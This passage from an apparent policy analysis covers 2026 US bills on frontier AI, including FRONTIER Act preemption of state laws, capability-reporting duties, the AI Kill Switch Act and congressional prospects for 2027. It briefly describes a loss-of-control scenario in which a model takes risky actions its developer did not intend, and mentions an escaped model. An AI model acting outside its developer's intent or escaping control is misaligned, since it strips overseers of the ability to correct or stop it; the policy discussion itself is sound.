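In return, states could not impose new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic AI risks. According to the sponsors' summary, this provision targets the California, New York and Illinois laws, although a state might use the word "new" to defend a law it already has. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the preemption and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers. The preemption would matter most if a later Congress weakened the federal duties, because the state laws could no longer serve as a fallback.

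Two other House bills are narrower. One, from June, would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). This would help with alarming test results that involve no victim, which cyber incident law does not cover.

The AI Kill Switch Act followed on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order a developer to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The bill focuses on a "loss-of-control scenario," in which a model takes a risky action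 that its developer did not intend (Rozen, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026). It may therefore fit an escaped model better than one that a criminal uses to plan an attack.

### Prospects from January 2027

These bills will expire with the current Congress, but Trahan is already revising the FRONTIER Act. The new version would give independent evaluators embedded access to the largest developers and require reports of near misses. It would also let the government order specific fixes, or pause a model, when a developer fails to reduce catastrophic risk adequately. This power could matter a great deal because Trahan does not describe it as limited to imminent risks.

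Democrats won both houses in November. The day after the election, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that in the first few months of 2027 Congress would pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. Democrats then looked likely to win as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. With 56 senators, they would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster.

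A bill would also need the president's signature. Hashim thinks the election result and softer opposition from AI companies make Trump more likely to sign, but this is a guess, and Trump opposed regulation as recently as September. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. On those early seat counts, that would require votes from at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

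Democrats may not agree among themselves either. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the party to divide because the candidates who won hold very different views. It would be hard to write a bill in a few months that gives the government power to approve models, preempts some state laws and satisfies both the president and a divided majority. Until such a bill passes, the export letter and the voluntary request remain the government's quickest ways to delay a model.
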